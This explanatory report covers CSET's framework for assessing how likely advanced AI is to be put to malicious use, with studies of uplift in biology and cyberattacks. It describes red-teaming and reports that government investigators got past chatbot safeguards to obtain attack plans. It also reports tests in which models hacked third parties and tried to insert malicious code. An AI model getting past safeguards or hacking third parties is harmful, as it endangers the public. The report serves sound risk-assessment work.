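# CSET's framework for assessing the likelihood of malicious AI use

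## What the brief asks and what its answer looks like

General-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, can write computer code, explain laboratory techniques and draft persuasive letters. Researchers call it malicious use when someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, as distinct from accidents and harm that a system causes unprompted. Few dispute that malicious use happens, but it is much harder to say how likely any given form of it is, or how much AI adds to what a malicious person could already do with a search engine.

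In March 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a short guide for policymakers, *How to Assess the Likelihood of Malicious Use of Advanced AI Systems*, by Josh A. Goldstein, a CSET researcher, and Girish Sastry. The brief condenses their longer paper, *The PPOu Framework*, published in October 2024 in the proceedings of a conference on AI and ethics. Sastry was then at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had an obvious stake in the subject, though he and Goldstein write openly that a company under pressure to release a product may not test it thoroughly. Sastry has since become an independent researcher, according to *Girish Sastry*, his profile page at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research.

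Goldstein and Sastry took up the question of how likely malicious AI use is because so much policy already depended on the answer. Some AI companies had cited misuse as a reason to keep control over who could use their models, and legislators and researchers had cited it in calling for regulation. Others wanted to halt the development of more capable models, partly because the misuse of existing ones was so poorly understood. Yet the CSET brief describes disagreement among experts about how much bad actors will misuse AI, how useful it will be to them compared with tools that don't use AI, and how much its capabilities will change in the coming years.

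The brief asks how likely people are to use X, a particular AI system, for Y, a particular harmful application. For instance, X could be a new language model and Y could be guiding a novice through making a dangerous biological agent. A vague worry such as "AI could help terrorists" is hard to test until a researcher specifies the system and what it would help them do.

Analysts often treat the risk of misuse as a function of its likelihood and the severity of the harm. The brief covers only likelihood and leaves severity to other research. That keeps the task manageable, but it means the framework cannot rank kinds of misuse by risk. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords or money, may be far more likely than a biological attack but far less deadly. A government deciding where to spend its money needs to consider both likelihood and severity.

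Goldstein and Sastry limit their scope in three further ways. They consider general-purpose systems, such as a chatbot that can produce hate speech, but not a program built solely to pick out faces of a certain type. They discuss assessment but not preventive measures such as guardrails and methods for tracing AI-generated content. They also focus mainly on human users and say much less about systems that act on their own. This last limit has become the most outdated. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to the AI company Anthropic, AI executed 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations. People still chose the system and the target in that case, so the question about X and Y still applies, though it fits less well when an agent picks its own methods.

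### Three stages

PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. In the biological example, researchers at the plausibility stage investigate whether the model can give a novice workable guidance even once. At the performance stage, they measure uplift, which is how much further the novice gets with the model than without it. For observed use, they look at whether anyone has used the model for this purpose, who did so, and how often.

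| Stage | Guiding question | Methods | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can X do Y, or something close to it, even once? | Red-teaming, in which people probe a system as an adversary would; probing by other AI models | How useful X would be to a bad actor; whether a system that failed the test lacks the ability or the testers failed to draw it out |
| Performance | How well does X do Y? | Static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions; laboratory, survey and field experiments; models of what X adds for a bad actor | Which actors will try; how their attempts will fare against real defences |
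| Observed use | Do people use X for Y in the real world? | Monitoring by AI companies; journalism and open-source investigation; databases of incidents | What nobody has detected; whether future systems, or variants of Y, will follow the same pattern |

The last column shows why the framework has three stages. A successful red-teaming exercise shows that a misuse is feasible, but not whether a criminal would bother to attempt it. An experiment can show that X beats the alternatives, but it uses volunteers rather than terrorists, and it may omit the police, spam filters and laboratory suppliers that would hinder a real attacker. Records of actual misuse provide some of this missing evidence, but only for misuse that is discovered.

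Goldstein and Sastry advise policymakers not to focus exclusively on any one stage, since some uncertainty will always remain. They also hope that knowing the stages will help officials judge claims about misuse, put headlines in context and understand the work of the AI safety institutes, which governments had begun to set up to test advanced models. In practice, officials would first ask which stage a finding belongs to. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot has named a dangerous pathogen and described how to produce it, that is evidence of plausibility. It doesn't show that attacks have become easier, because the same description may be easy to find online. Officials can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate a risk. If an AI company reports that it has caught no one using its model for biological weapons, that is a finding about observed use, and it is weak evidence of what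 the model could do for someone careful enough to avoid being caught.

The stages do not always follow the order in the table. Performance tests take a long time, so researchers may still be running them while investigators collect cases of real misuse. A case can also lead red-teamers to return to the first stage and test for something they had not considered before the system's release.

### Choosing what to test

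Before any of this can start, somebody has to pick the Ys. X is usually obvious, since it is the system that a company is about to release. The possible harmful applications of a general-purpose system are close to endless. Goldstein and Sastry call this preliminary step Stage 0 and suggest five places to look for candidates:

- experts in different fields
- past incidents and misuse of related technology, such as the previous generation of systems
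- existing taxonomies of risk, which researchers can follow down to specific applications
- the concerns of policymakers
- threat modelling, a structured search for the points at which a high-risk system is vulnerable

An early source for such a list is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on threats to digital, physical and political security. It covered the same subject as the later CSET brief, but more broadly. It forecast a wide range of threats and proposed responses, while Goldstein and Sastry offer a procedure for examining one threat at a time. The Future of Life Institute, in *How to prepare for malicious AI* (2018), welcomed the report and called it only the beginning of the understanding the subject needed.

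Most of the five routes start from worries that somebody already has, and the authors admit that this sets a limit. The framework can reduce uncertainty only about the Ys to which researchers apply it. Their example is an AI system that can imitate voices and has access to a radio. If nobody asks whether such a system could break into the US Federal Aviation Administration's channels and cause a catastrophic accident, no red team will look for the relevant abilities and no experimenter will check whether pilots would believe the voice.

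*Voice Cloning Air Traffic Control*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2025, took up a very similar question. It covered how an attacker could clone controllers' voices with consumer devices and public tools, and where aircraft would be most at risk. Aviation radio helps an impostor because its sound quality is low and it has no way to authenticate a speaker. The talk was to include simulated attacks, which would count as evidence of plausibility, though for a narrower tool than the one Goldstein and Sastry imagined. The limit they describe remains, because the talk covers only one Y and the number of Ys nobody has asked about is still unknown.

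### From a judgment to a number

A researcher who works through all three stages ends up with a structured judgment, for example that the model can do a harmful task, that it helps a novice somewhat more than a search engine does, and that a few people have tried to use it that way. Goldstein and Sastry give no rule for combining these findings into a probability, so two careful readers of the same evidence can disagree about how worried to be but can't say by how much. Two other research groups have tried to go further.

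*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft. They break a possible disaster into a chain of events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. The AI version covers accidents as well as misuse, and severity as well as likelihood. It also addresses the problem of the unasked Y more systematically than Stage 0 does. Assessors work through a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its means of acting on the world and the parts of society it could affect, and they build scenarios for each. They may still miss some risks, but the taxonomy makes them less likely to consider only familiar ones.

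The inputs are whatever evidence the assessors can find, from benchmark scores and red-teaming results to theoretical arguments and expert opinion. For a simple case of misuse the calculation looks like this, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The factors match the three stages in the CSET brief fairly well. Plausibility testing helps assess whether the capability exists, and performance and observed use help assess whether people will misuse it. The stages are less useful for assessing the last factor, which includes defences and luck.

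Assessors choose one of nine bands of likelihood, from between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and one of six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A fixed table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. A report card then shows the highest level for each group of system characteristics, next to a log of the assumptions behind it. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands to exact probabilities because a point estimate for an unprecedented event would suggest a precision that nobody has.

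Multiplying the three factors compounds their uncertainty. Suppose assessors can place each factor only within a tenfold range: 0.1 to 1 for the capability, 0.01 to 0.1 for misuse and 0.01 to 0.1 for harm. The product then lies anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, a thousandfold range. The method is also designed to lean towards caution. When team members still differ after discussing their reasons, they use the highest of their revised estimates, and the report card shows the worst scenario rather than the average one. That is a defensible choice for a safety assessment, but readers should not take the final number as anyone's best guess. CSET aims for breadth rather than depth on any single threat, and defends "a mediocre answer to the right question".

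Jackson and colleagues begin with a different complaint, about the thresholds many AI companies have published for when a model's hacking abilities call for extra safeguards. The wording is often vague, such as "meaningful" uplift or "significant" help, and frequently there is no clear baseline for comparison. A model is either over the threshold or under it, and few thresholds include numbers. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations, but later dropped the figure for reasons Jackson and colleagues do not know.

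CSET's framework uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable with a few possible states and each arrow shows one variable influencing another. In its example of AI-assisted phishing, the nodes include how credible the messages are, who the attacker is, how often defences detect an attack and how quickly defenders adapt. The modellers set starting probabilities for nodes with no incoming arrows, and specify how every other node's probabilities depend on the states of the nodes that feed it. When they enter new evidence at one node, the network recalculates the rest. The output is a probability for each state of the threshold, such as low, medium, high or intolerable.

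Where data are scarce, the modellers use expert opinion and weight it as if it were a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert puts the chance that a phishing message succeeds at 20 percent, and the modellers count this opinion as ten cases, two of them successful. If three of the next thirty real cases succeed, the new estimate is (2 + 3) / (10 + 30), or 12.5 percent. If they had counted the opinion as a hundred cases, the same evidence would have left the estimate near 18 percent. Somebody still has to choose the weight, but the network makes that choice visible, which is a real advantage over a paragraph of prose.

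Users of the network can also change one input at a time to see which advance in AI, or which defensive measure, would shift the result most. Or they can set an outcome and work backwards to its most likely causes. These exercises don't require much trust in the absolute numbers and may prove more useful than the headline probability.

The approach has considerable limitations, which Jackson and colleagues list. There is little data on AI-enabled attacks. Industry reports, a main source for baselines, may overstate a threat because their publishers sell protection against it. Practical networks often reduce an attack to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. There is no objective dataset of intolerable risks to validate the result against, and a network soon goes out of date if nobody updates it.

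Both methods also rely on expert judgment, which has a poor record. Goldstein and Sastry note that by 2023, expert forecasts of AI progress on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, had fallen well behind actual progress. They also cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, where most of the papers had a success rate below 50 percent. Still, an official who calls an attack "plausible" also has a rough probability in mind, and stating it as a number at least lets later evidence correct it. The case for numbers is strongest in fields like cybersecurity, which has long collected incident data and continues to produce new evidence. It is weakest for biological attacks, where there are very few cases to learn from and a precise-looking figure would be mostly opinion.

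Even with a perfect estimate, a government would still have to decide how to act on it. Jackson and colleagues consider the line between tolerable and intolerable risk a question for society that statistics cannot answer. They add that the people who bear the risk of AI-enabled attacks rarely control it, and that public opinion may take a long time to force a change in safety standards.

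## Plausibility: can the system do it at all?

A plausibility test starts by identifying the skills that the malicious use requires. For a language model that might help someone engineer a dangerous biological agent, Goldstein and Sastry mention familiarity with such agents. Testers define what would count as the model doing the task, and then experts in the field try to get the model to do it.

The same model could pass one team's test and fail another's, depending on what each team counts as success. One team might only require the model to name a suitable pathogen, while another might require written instructions that a virologist considers workable, or want to see a novice follow them in a laboratory. A headline saying that a chatbot can help make a bioweapon therefore means little until the reader knows what the testers counted as help.

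Testers usually make the attempt by red-teaming. They reword their requests, connect the model to specialist software such as biological design tools, or add a program that lets it try again after a failure. If the developer gives them enough access, they can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on the dangerous task. A model that can't do Y even after such training probably can't do it as released. In 2024, when Goldstein and Sastry were writing, nobody had a robust way to determine a model's abilities from its internal workings, so testers had to infer them from its outputs.

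Success at a task close to Y can be enough to show that Y is plausible. For example, if a model can devise new, harmless chemical formulas, it could plausibly devise harmful ones, so testers don't have to design a real poison. But someone has to decide how close the task must be to Y, and there is no standard measure for that.

Goldstein and Sastry suggest a safety margin, an idea they borrow from safety-critical engineering. Models often improve after their initial training, as people fine-tune them or give them better tools, and the size of past improvements indicates how wide the margin should be. Suppose testers would call Y plausible for any model that scores 80 on a set of related tasks, and later improvements have typically added 15 points to similar models' scores. A model that scores 70 should then count as plausibly able to do Y, because someone could probably close the gap after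 its release. The margin matters most for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies once someone finds a way to improve them.

### Who does the testing

An AI company can have its own staff do the testing, hire outside contractors or work with an independent overseer. Company staff often know the most about getting the best performance from a model, because much of that expertise is in the leading companies. But they may know little about virology or explosives, they can fall into groupthink, and they have limited time. Pressure to release a product also gives them a reason to play down a risk or leave an awkward Y untested.

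Contractors bring a wider range of expertise and are less exposed to the company's culture. In principle, they can also warn the public if a company releases a system too early. But they often have to sign nondisclosure agreements that protect the company's trade secrets, and those who hope for more work have another reason to keep quiet. Goldstein and Sastry want researchers to find out whether the agreements deter testers from speaking up about a dangerous capability, or about a company that misrepresents their results.

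An independent overseer, such as a government institute, has less of a stake in the release date. It can decide when secrecy is justified and make findings public when necessary. It can also vet each tester once, whereas three companies with separate programmes would each have to vet the same person. Goldstein and Sastry have in mind something like the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American body that crash-tests cars. An overseer needs money and staff to test well, and it may lack the companies' best techniques, so Goldstein and Sastry suggest that companies might have to share their testing tools or admit auditors to their premises. Government could also limit itself to a few mandatory tests and leave lower-risk ones to the companies.

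By 2026 the United States had a similar but voluntary arrangement. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models before their release. In May Google, Microsoft and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, agreed to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, so every major American developer now participates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

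Participation remains voluntary. President Trump has signed an executive order to create a framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers can choose whether to take part in that too, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). A company that expects an embarrassing result can therefore decline.

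Government testers seem to find things that companies miss. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes how American and British testers found previously unknown weaknesses in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic says it combines government testing with the work of specialist teams and public bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Goldstein and Sastry had proposed such bounties for the most serious misuse risks.

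Researchers who test a company's system without an invitation risk having their accounts closed or being threatened with legal action. Goldstein and Sastry cite a proposal by Longpre and colleagues for a legal and technical safe harbour that would protect good-faith researchers from both. Goldstein and Sastry also imagine an industry of AI auditors who sell red-teaming as a service, and hope that competition would raise its quality. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, competition could just as easily reward lenient ones.

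Giving more testers deeper access creates its own risks. A tester might share the model with others, and a model fine-tuned to be dangerous is itself a hazard. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes British government tests in which models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

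Human experts are scarce, so researchers also use AI systems as red-teamers. Evaluating an answer is often easier than producing one, and an AI system can easily generate many test cases. In 2024 Goldstein and Sastry called AI red-teaming nascent and thought it would be well suited to the tedious search for security flaws. AI has since become very good at that search. In June 2026 a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos, an Anthropic model, had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. Those targets were computer systems rather than other AI models. Testing whether a chatbot could help with a biological attack is harder to automate, because the testing system must also check whether the biology is right.

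### When a system fails the test

If testers conclude that a system cannot do something, they may not have found how to bring the ability out. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. People often discover, by trial and error, abilities that an AI system's developers did not expect. Small changes to a request can matter, and Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which a model performed better when the request began with an instruction to take a deep breath.

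For this reason a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Suppose testers start out thinking it as likely as not that a model has some ability, and that their methods would reveal it 60 percent of the time if it were there. If the model does Y in front of them, the question is more or less settled. If it fails, the chance that it has the ability drops only to about 29 percent:

P(able | failed test) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

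If the testers' methods would reveal the ability 95 percent of the time, the probability that the system has it after a failed test would be about 5 percent. Testers rarely know how good their methods are, so they can't tell how much a failure should reassure them.

Testers may also stop too soon. If an approach works once in 10,000 attempts, a team that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it work. If members of the public made a million attempts, about 100 would succeed. Even a thorough test goes out of date quickly, because its results may not hold for a model with different training or guardrails, or for a more capable successor.

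A chatbot that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to provide detailed information about them, which someone could obtain by getting past its safeguards. To find out what the model can do, testers need a version without those safeguards. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, the companies working with CAISI have agreed to provide models with limited or no guardrails. Tests of the public version are still useful because they show what an ordinary customer could get from it.

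### A classroom exercise and a covert test

The best-known early test of a chatbot's potential for biological misuse was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Soice and colleagues described in a June 2023 paper. Students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and give instructions for making them. The paper attracted attention from policymakers and the press.

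The exercise was reasonable evidence of plausibility, but nobody checked whether students with Google would have done just as well. Goldstein and Sastry considered it premature to draw any conclusion from it about the biosecurity risk. Later studies made that comparison, with less clear-cut results. The chatbots of 2023 are also long out of date, so the exercise is now mainly of historical interest.

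Three years later the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, ran a more elaborate test at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), is dated October 16 and was released to the public in November. GAO chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most widely used chatbots. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The companies did not know about the tests at the time.

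GAO investigators tested each chatbot only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Markus Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) that they planned to end each test when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They obtained an attack plan from every chatbot in less than 12 hours. All four chatbots' safeguards responded at some point, but the investigators got around them using common techniques.

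Brinsa adds that the investigators' prepared prompts failed on all four chatbots. If the investigators had stopped there, they would have recorded four negative results for systems that went on to produce attack plans within hours.

GAO judged the plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry out plans made with the information provided. To check this, investigators did research and surveillance and consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander. They did not build a device, and Brinsa notes that safety and time constraints kept them from verifying every step. GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which chatbot produced which plan, so the results cannot be used to rank the companies.

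The report's appendices include the companies' replies. ABC News reported that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (the current name of Grok's maker) all told GAO that they continually test their systems and had strengthened their safeguards since the spring. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic disputed GAO's comparison between the models and wrote that it adds layers of protection on the assumption that any single one can fail. SpaceXAI pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, which the company considers lower-risk and moderates under different rules.

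According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policies. That failure rate of under 1 percent doesn't refute GAO's finding, because a plausibility test requires only one success, and a few bad answers among hundreds may be all an attacker needs. The rate is more useful for judging how reliable the chatbot would be as a tool. GAO would have to repeat its tests to find out whether the improvements made since the spring work.

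Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports the companies' best objection, which was that GAO had no control group to show whether someone could have found the same material with a search engine. GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots added speed by assembling it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. That may well be true, but the four tests timed only people using a chatbot, so they don't show how long the same planning would take without one.

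GAO's tests are stronger evidence than the MIT exercise that a chatbot can do the task, because specialists checked the output, but neither shows how much the chatbot helps.

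## Performance: how much does the system help?

Goldstein and Sastry treat a system's performance as evidence of how likely people are to misuse it, because a criminal with a working method has little reason to switch to AI unless it does the job better, more reliably, more cheaply or more easily. If a model is expensive and unreliable, and the malware it writes is no better than what hackers already have, few of them will use it.

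Kapoor and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024 about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools.

### Compared with what?

Researchers measure uplift by comparing what people achieve with the AI system to what they achieve with an alternative, called the baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model to the next. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the change in a user's capacity to cause harm, which fits the CSET framework most closely.

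The choice of baseline can change how much an AI system appears to help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices a test about human pathogens. Novices with only the internet scored 10 percent and novices with AI scored 41 percent. Experts without AI scored 31 percent, and the AI models on their own averaged 41 percent. The uplift was therefore 31 points compared with internet search, 10 points compared with experts, and zero compared with the models alone. The 10-point lead over experts may be overstated, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

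The right baseline depends on the concern. For an AI system that might carry out cyberattacks by itself, Goldstein and Sastry suggest comparing it with human experts. If the concern is only that it will find software bugs, existing automated bug-finding programs are a better comparison. A large team using these programs is a harder baseline to beat than one person.

Baselines also shift over time. Search engines now include AI summaries, which Zhang and colleagues had to keep away from their internet-only group. A company releasing a new model might reasonably compare it with models already on sale, but that can hide a steady rise across releases. Five releases that each add three points would add fifteen in total, even though no single increase looks alarming.

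### Static benchmarks

A static benchmark works like a written exam. If researchers think a model needs graduate-level knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous biological agent, they might give it a graduate biology exam. These tests are fairly cheap to run, and researchers can give every model the same questions.

Goldstein and Sastry list several reasons the scores can mislead. The answers may have been in the model's training data, or the model may exploit a quirk of the exam, such as the right answer often being the longest. Developers may also tune a model to the test. In tightly controlled fields such as nuclear science, it is hard to write an exam that many groups can use.

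Companies could once offer reassurance by pointing to biology benchmarks on which their models did worse than experts, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group. That argument began to fail in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), which sets tasks combining biology and software, leading models match or exceed experts.

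Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers think are the most relevant to real risks, so the hardest tasks are still worth testing. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026 because existing benchmarks may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work. But even a perfect benchmark would measure only the model, and misuse usually involves a person who has to understand the model's advice and act on it.

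### Experiments with people

In a laboratory or survey experiment, researchers control who gets the AI system or sees its output. Goldstein and Sastry cite a 2023 study by Spitale and colleagues, who showed people false tweets written by humans and by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Participants were worse at spotting the false tweets written by GPT-3. This design isolates the effect of the AI, but people judging tweets for a researcher may not behave as they do when scrolling on their phones.

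Field experiments avoid that problem because they take place in ordinary life. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether someone could use a language model to fake public opinion. They sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 US state legislators and recorded how often and at what length their offices replied. The offices answered the AI letters only a few percent less often than the human ones. A lobbyist could therefore probably convince most offices that a large number of invented constituents were real, though a reply doesn't mean the letter changed anyone's vote.

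Researchers can't do the same for most serious misuse. To learn how the Internet Research Agency, a Russian-backed propaganda organisation, would use a new model, they would have to give it the model. They can't release a pathogen to see whether it works. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking for harmless opportunities to test performance, such as adding AI-written messages to the fake phishing emails that companies already send to train their staff.

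### Biology, on paper and in the laboratory

Early biological trials compared written plans. In a 2024 RAND study, 15 teams planned attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. It is now of historical interest as an early study with a comparison group, which the MIT exercise lacked.

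Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). All the novices could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with safety filters off. They worked without instruction on tasks that together model the production of a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

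Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out, and almost all of them expected higher rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports median predictions of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 16 and 8 percent.

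The result is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks, because so few people finished that one or two more successes would have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

On partial progress, however, the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In one core task, growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though they chose this analysis after seeing the results. The difference in cell growing had a p-value of 0.059, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large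 about 6 percent of the time. That falls well short of the standard that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005.

The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with similar models. Its 57 novices worked through eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates this gain. The study was only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI.

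The results differ partly because the studies defined success differently. In Zhang's study the task ended with a written answer, and a model could supply most of it. In the laboratory, novices still had to do the work by hand, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. To succeed on Active Site's main measure, novices also had to complete three hard tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues scored each question separately. On the one set of problems where AI brought no gain, all the participants received the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the searching that AI would otherwise have saved them.

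Bad advice was another cause of failure. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the trial's chat logs and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND, looking at a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 29 began their last laboratory attempt with a workable plan. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. People who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab, so those without a workable plan might not have succeeded as often if they had been given one. Still, lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to.

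Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift today. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result predicted that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. No repeat appears to have been published, so the best laboratory evidence concerns models about a year and a half old.

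Gupta and colleagues provide more recent evidence, though again from written plans. In a pre-release test by Amazon, novices planned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks using a search engine or an AI model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used. Some AI-assisted plans contained instructions of expert quality, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological attacks. An expert-sounding answer is therefore a poor guide to uplift.

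Using these trials to estimate likelihood requires further judgment. Parry and colleagues also asked respondents for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after respondents learned the trial's results. It rose to 0.7 percent when they imagined a future trial with success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without.

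### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics think trials like Active Site's test the wrong people. A novice starts so far from a working weapon that even a large improvement may not be enough for them to build one. A trained biologist has less to learn, asks better questions and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. If the critics are right, AI could make skilled people dangerous well before a novice trial showed any effect.

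However, there are far more novices than experts. Suppose AI raises the chance of success for each of 10 skilled attackers from 20 to 30 percent, which adds one expected success. AI would also add one if it raised the chance for each of 10,000 novices by a hundredth of a percentage point. No trial of 153 people could detect such a small gain, so a null result cannot rule it out. How much each group matters depends on how many people in it would ever try, which uplift trials do not measure.

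Some evidence also suggests that beginners gain more. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people hacking challenges, half of them with AI. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. But most of the estimates were not statistically significant, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, and the trial did not include expert hackers, the group the critics worry about most.

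The groups may also be less distinct than they sound, because a determined novice may not stay one for long. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists argue that people can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks or months, though expert judgment takes years. They believe the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

The critics are right about the gap in the evidence. METR, which collaborated on the Active Site trial, acknowledges that the trial covered only one kind of threat and wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now. Those studies will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. Novice trials are still useful, but a reassuring result from one should not settle how much a model could help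 a team of biologists.

### The attacker's costs

Some questions about performance are easier to answer by modelling costs than by running an experiment. In 2023 Micah Musser modelled how much money a propagandist would save by using a language model to write posts. The saving depends partly on how many of the model's outputs are usable, because someone has to check them all and discard the rest, and partly on how likely the operation is to be discovered.

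A simplified version with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose a human writer costs $1 per post. A model produces a draft for 1 cent, and a person spends 20 cents' worth of time checking it. Then:

cost per usable post = $0.21 / share of drafts that are usable

Suppose also that the AI company sometimes detects the operation and closes its accounts, and that replacing them adds an average of 20 cents per usable post.

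| Share usable | Cost per usable post | Saving over a human writer | Saving if accounts need replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0.30 | 70% | 50% |
| 30% | $0.70 | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | $2.10 | none | none |

With no detection, using the language model costs more than it saves when fewer than 21 percent of its drafts are usable. Nearly all the cost comes from checking the drafts, so a propagandist would gain a lot from a more reliable model but little from a cheaper one. Detection makes each post more expensive, so it can matter even when it doesn't stop the operation. The weakness of such cost models is that outsiders have to guess the inputs, and not every propagandist cares much about saving money.

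Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) make a related argument about hacking benchmarks in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. A high score shows that a model can do a task, but attackers also care about whether it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill and gets past defences. A model that does the task better also gives attackers little help if that task wasn't what limited them.

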